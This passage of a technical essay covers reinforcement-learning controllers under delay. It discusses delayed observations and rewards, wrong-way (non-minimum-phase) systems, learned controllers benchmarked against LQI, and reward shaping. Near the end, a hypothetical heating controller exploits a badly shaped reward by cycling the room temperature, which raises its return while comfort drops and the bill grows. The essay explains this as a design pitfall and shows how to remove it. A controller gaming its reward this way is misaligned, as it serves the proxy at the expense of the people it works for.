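This state is Markov because it contains all the information available to the controller that could help predict what comes next. *Blind Decision Making* (2020) describes the result as an equivalent Markov decision process, so any standard learning algorithm can run on it. Adding the queued commands to the current state works the same way for late actions.

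Adding the pending actions to the state multiplies the number of states. With five possible actions and a delay of six steps, each original state becomes 5⁶ = 15,625 states, one for each possible history of actions. For the heating controller, with six water temperatures and a six-hour delay, each would become 46,656. A neural network needs only six extra inputs instead of a table entry for every history, but it still has to learn how the six pending actions combine.

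In *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (2003), Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht analysed delayed observations, actions and costs together. They showed that a problem with constant or random delays reduces to one without delays but with more states. Their argument relies on the fact that a cost can arrive at a different step from the one that caused it, if it is discounted correctly.

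When a reward is merely late, a much simpler remedy may be enough. The learning algorithm can hold each transition until its reward arrives and then store the two together. If every charge comes six hours late and γ = 0.99, this divides all returns by the same factor, 0.94, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The controller needs no record of pending actions to choose well. The remedy also works for variable delays if each charge is labelled with the hour it refers to. The agents of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had no such correction, so their results show the effect of ignoring the delay. The remedy doesn't work for a daily bill, because the bill doesn't correspond to a single action.

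There is no such shortcut when observations arrive late. The controller could wait for the latest observation before choosing each action, but *Blind Decision Making* points out that many real-time systems cannot pause. For example, a heat pump keeps heating while the controller waits.

Random delays enlarge the state further because the controller also needs the age of its latest observation. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* concentrates on constant delays, which it describes as a good approximation in many real cases. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) tested a small problem with 20 states, five actions and maximum delays of up to four steps. If the delay could be anything from zero to four steps, each state would have 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 possible action histories, for a total of 15,620 states.

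The same paper compared two versions of the problem, one with more random transitions than the other. Randomness limits how well the controller can infer the current state. In a fully predictable system, it can work out the state exactly from the last observation and the pending actions. If each step has a 10% chance of an unexpected result, a prediction over four steps is right only about 66% of the time, and knowing the past actions cannot remove the remaining error.

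A controller can also predict the current state instead of giving the policy a long record of past actions. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues proposed this in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (2007), where they also proved that planning with delayed observations is computationally hard in general. Their algorithm learns a model of the system, runs it forward from the last observation through the pending actions, and treats the predicted state as the current one. The policy's input stays the same size however long the delay is. The method suits systems with little randomness, because a single predicted state leaves out the other states the system could be in. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) applies learned models of the environment, known as world models, to the same problem.

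An engineer who doesn't know the delay can let the controller learn its effects. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite Hester and Stone, who did this for a robot vehicle with slow brakes by adding recent history to the state. The history has to be at least as long as the delay, so overestimating the delay is safer than underestimating it.

### Systems that first move the wrong way

Some physical systems respond to the right command by first moving in the wrong direction. Adding cold water to a steam boiler, for instance, can make the measured water level drop before it rises, because steam bubbles collapse. Control engineers call such systems non-minimum-phase. These systems are difficult for a learning controller because a good action at first earns lower rewards than doing nothing would.

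Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, used a chemical reactor of this kind as one of their test problems. Its behaviour follows from its transfer function:

$$G(s) = \frac{3.199 - 1.135\,s}{s^2 + 4.719\,s + 5.47}$$

The table below shows the response this formula gives when the controller switches at time zero to the constant input that eventually brings the output from 0 to a target of 1. If the controller did nothing, the squared error would stay at 1.

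| Seconds after the change | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

For almost half a second, or nearly five control steps of 0.1 seconds, the correct input earns a worse reward than no input. Whether the controller learns to accept this loss depends on its discount factor. For a system that starts at rest, the transfer function links the discounted output y to the discounted input u at any discount rate ρ:

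$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,y(t)\,dt \;=\; G(\rho)\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(t)\,dt$$

The numerator of G is zero at ρ = 2.82, which corresponds to γ = 0.754 per step of 0.1 seconds. At that discount factor, the total discounted output is zero whatever the controller does, so if the reward were the output, every policy would have the same return. With a higher γ, the controller would learn to push the output up, but with a lower γ, G is negative and the controller would learn to push permanently in the wrong direction. In that case, its value estimates would be correct and its training curves flat, but the policy would be bad in practice.

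Penalising the squared error gives a similar threshold. Doing nothing scores better than the table's constant input at γ = 0.7 but worse at γ = 0.9. Agyei and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which was high enough for later gains to outweigh the reactor's initial wrong-way movement. If the reactor responded 30 times more slowly and the controller still acted every 0.1 seconds, the threshold for the output reward would be about 0.991, and a γ of 0.99 would be too low. The designer could then raise γ, at the risk of less stable value estimates, or have the controller act less often.

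Tavakkoli, Sarhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Model Free Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Controller for Setpoint Tracking*, trained two DDPG controllers on a similar system. The first multiplied the state variables by three learned numbers, called gains, and the second was an ordinary neural network. They compared both with a linear-quadratic integral controller (LQI), a classical design that also multiplies the state variables by gains but calculates the best gains from a known model. One state variable is the running total of the error, which removes any lasting deviation from the target.

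| | LQI | DDPG, three gains | DDPG, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest movement the wrong way | 7.7% | 7.7% | 22.5% |
| Largest overshoot | 21.5% | 45.1% | 15.3% |
| Settling time (seconds) | 6.7 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Delay margin (seconds) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

All three controllers reached the target. The neural network settled fastest but at first moved nearly three times as far the wrong way, so it had learned to accept an early loss. The three-gain controller had the same form as LQI and, apart from discounting, trained on the same cost, which LQI's gains minimize. It overshot more and settled more slowly than LQI, which suggests that DDPG stopped at poor gains.

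The delay margin is the most delay that can be added to a feedback loop before it becomes unstable. For a linear loop, it equals the phase margin, in radians, divided by the angular frequency at which the loop's gain falls to 1. For a neural network controller, engineers can find it by adding delay until the system starts to oscillate out of control. The three-gain controller's delay margin was 0.08 seconds, less than one 0.1-second control step, so one extra step of delay would have made the loop unstable.

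Instability caused by delay in the feedback loop is easy to mistake for a failure of learning, because both make the return fluctuate. An engineer can tell them apart by freezing the policy's network weights. If the machine still oscillates, the delay is a likely cause, and further work on the critic may not help.

### Four learned controllers against a classical one

Agyei and colleagues extended this comparison to DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the system and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. They tested them against LQI on four problems: the reactor, two masses joined by a spring, underwater vehicle steering, and the altitude of a small quadrotor drone. Every learned controller received the negative of LQI's cost as its reward at each step. Training on the reactor lasted 200,000 steps, with five random seeds per algorithm, and the main results come from the best saved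 version of each.

The reward is therefore prompt, and the study reports delay only as a delay margin. Its results show how well learned controllers cope with physical lag and disturbances, but not how well they learn from late rewards. The reactor results were:

| | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time (seconds) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Overshoot | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 12.6% | 34.5% |
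| Settling time (seconds) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Delay margin (seconds) | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Controllers that responded faster tolerated less extra delay. TD-MPC2 reached the target first but overshot so far that it settled last. When Agyei and colleagues added a sudden disturbance at 15 seconds and measurement noise from 20 seconds, all five controllers stayed stable. TD3 recovered from the disturbance in about 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 for LQI.

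The delay margins ranked differently for the system of two masses and a spring, where LQI had the shortest, at 0.17 seconds, and TD3 the longest, at 0.52 seconds. LQI followed the target more closely on this system but used more than twice as much control effort as any learned controller. Neither type of controller was consistently more tolerant of delay.

The hardest test, on the underwater vehicle, combined a large change of heading, limits on how far and how fast the rudder could move, vibrations missing from the training model, a disturbance and sensor noise. Only LQI became unstable. Its running total of the error kept growing while the rudder was at its limit, a problem called windup, so it kept commanding the rudder in the same direction after it should have reversed. The four learned controllers stayed stable even though they had not trained under these conditions, with overshoots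 of 20% for TD-MPC2, 23% for PPO, 46% for TD3 and 58% for DDPG.

This is good evidence that a learned controller can cope with limits that make a simple linear one fail. It is weaker evidence against classical control in general, because classical designs can include protection against windup and this one did not. Agyei and colleagues also used the same LQI cost weights on all four problems rather than tuning them for each, and they caution against concluding that the learned controller outperforms dedicated robust control methods.

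The learned controllers did fail during training. Agyei and colleagues counted the episodes in which the underwater vehicle's response became unstable or unbounded:

| | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable training episodes, average per run | 106 | 108 | 1,096 | 3,972 |
| Variance of the reward during training | 83 | 41 | 172 | 657 |

These counts describe the vehicle's movements, not the value estimates. They matter most when training on a real machine, since each such episode could damage it. Agyei and colleagues attribute PPO's count to its random exploration and TD-MPC2's to planning with a model that is still poor early in training. TD-MPC2's count also varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,104.

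Reporting the best saved version hides some of this instability, because a controller that finds a good policy and then loses it gets the same score as one that keeps it. For the underwater vehicle, Agyei and colleagues also give averages over the five seeds. TD3's overshoot averaged 11.1%, compared with 8.6% for the version in the main results, and its settling time averaged 3.5 seconds instead of 2.8. These gaps are modest, but TD-MPC2's settling time averaged 1.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds.

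On the real drone, all five controllers followed a sequence of altitude changes, although the learned ones had trained only on a simplified simulation. The learned controllers' rise times increased from 0.20–0.30 seconds in simulation to 0.60–0.80 seconds on the drone, while LQI's increased from 0.23 to 0.30. TD-MPC2 slowed the most, from 0.21 to 0.80 seconds.

The preprint of this study (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) concludes that the learned controllers did not perform significantly better than simple state feedback. The 2026 version limits that conclusion to standard regulation tasks and describes learned controllers as more promising where classical methods face fundamental limits. A classical controller is the more sensible first choice for a system with a good model, a prompt reward and few constraints, and it avoids the convergence problem.

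### Hand-made rewards along the way

Designers often add smaller rewards by hand when the outcome that matters comes late. Sastry, Poudel and Li (2026) did this in *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* for a simulated robot that maps an unknown area. The robot stores possible routes as a graph, which becomes slow to search as it grows, so a controller trained with PPO decides which points to delete. Deleting the wrong point may do no harm until much later, when the robot needs a route through it. The result also depends on obstacles that the simulator places at random in each episode.

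At each step the controller receives

$$R_t = g_t - 0.05\,N_t$$

where g is the newly mapped share of the free space and N is the average number of attempts the robot needed to find its next move. At the end it receives a bonus of 240(eᶜ − 1), where C is the share of the area mapped by then. Sastry and colleagues say that the step rewards help with credit assignment.

In the dense environments used for training, the robot mapped about 12% of the area, so the gains g add up to roughly 0.12 over the whole episode, while the final bonus is about 31. Three steps with a single attempt each subtract 0.15 from the reward, more than all the gains together. Without the bonus, the controller would mainly learn to make the next move easy to find, whether or not that helped to map the area. The bonus makes the total reward follow the real goal, but it brings back the delay that the step rewards were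 supposed to shorten.

The random obstacles make the bonus noisy. In the short, dense task, the mapped share had a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points between episodes, while learned deletion beat random deletion by only 0.8 points. It takes about 180 episodes of each method for that difference to reach two standard errors. Replaying the same obstacle layouts for both methods, as in the baselines for random disturbances, could reduce that number.

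The table gives the average percentage of the area mapped in dense environments:

| Deletion method | 100 moves | 1,000 moves | 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 29.8 | 32.0 |
| Random | 11.2 | 23.0 | 29.8 |
| Learned | 12.0 | 31.1 | 34.2 |

The learned controller removed up to 96% of the graph and made long runs up to twice as fast. Compared with a robot that deleted nothing, it mapped less in the short task, which resembled its training, and slightly more in the two longer ones. The gain at 2,000 moves is only about 1.3 standard errors if the 100 runs per method were independent, so it is safer to conclude that deletion did little harm to long runs than that it improved the mapping. Sastry and colleagues found that performance was extremely sensitive to the training settings. They varied the deletion method but not the reward, so their comparison does not show how much the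 step rewards contributed.

A hand-made reward can also create a new goal. Suppose a designer pays the heating controller 0.10 euros for every degree by which it warms a room towards 19 degrees, and charges nothing when the room cools. If letting the room cool by one degree and heating it up again costs 0.06 euros, the controller gains 0.04 euros each time and learns to keep repeating the cycle. Its return rises while the house gets less comfortable and the real bill goes up. Charging 0.10 euros for each degree of cooling removes the profit, which is the principle behind potential-based shaping. The designer has to plot the original reward separately from the added one to catch such a mistake.

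A controller can learn from early signals without making them part of the reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work by Mann and colleagues on recommender systems, where the true reward may take weeks to arrive and the learning method uses what users do in the meantime. The heating controller could similarly use an electricity meter and a thermometer to predict each charge within the hour, train on the prediction, and correct it when the real charge arrives six hours later. A poor prediction would mislead the controller only until the correction, whereas a badly chosen bonus would mislead it for as long as it stayed in the reward.
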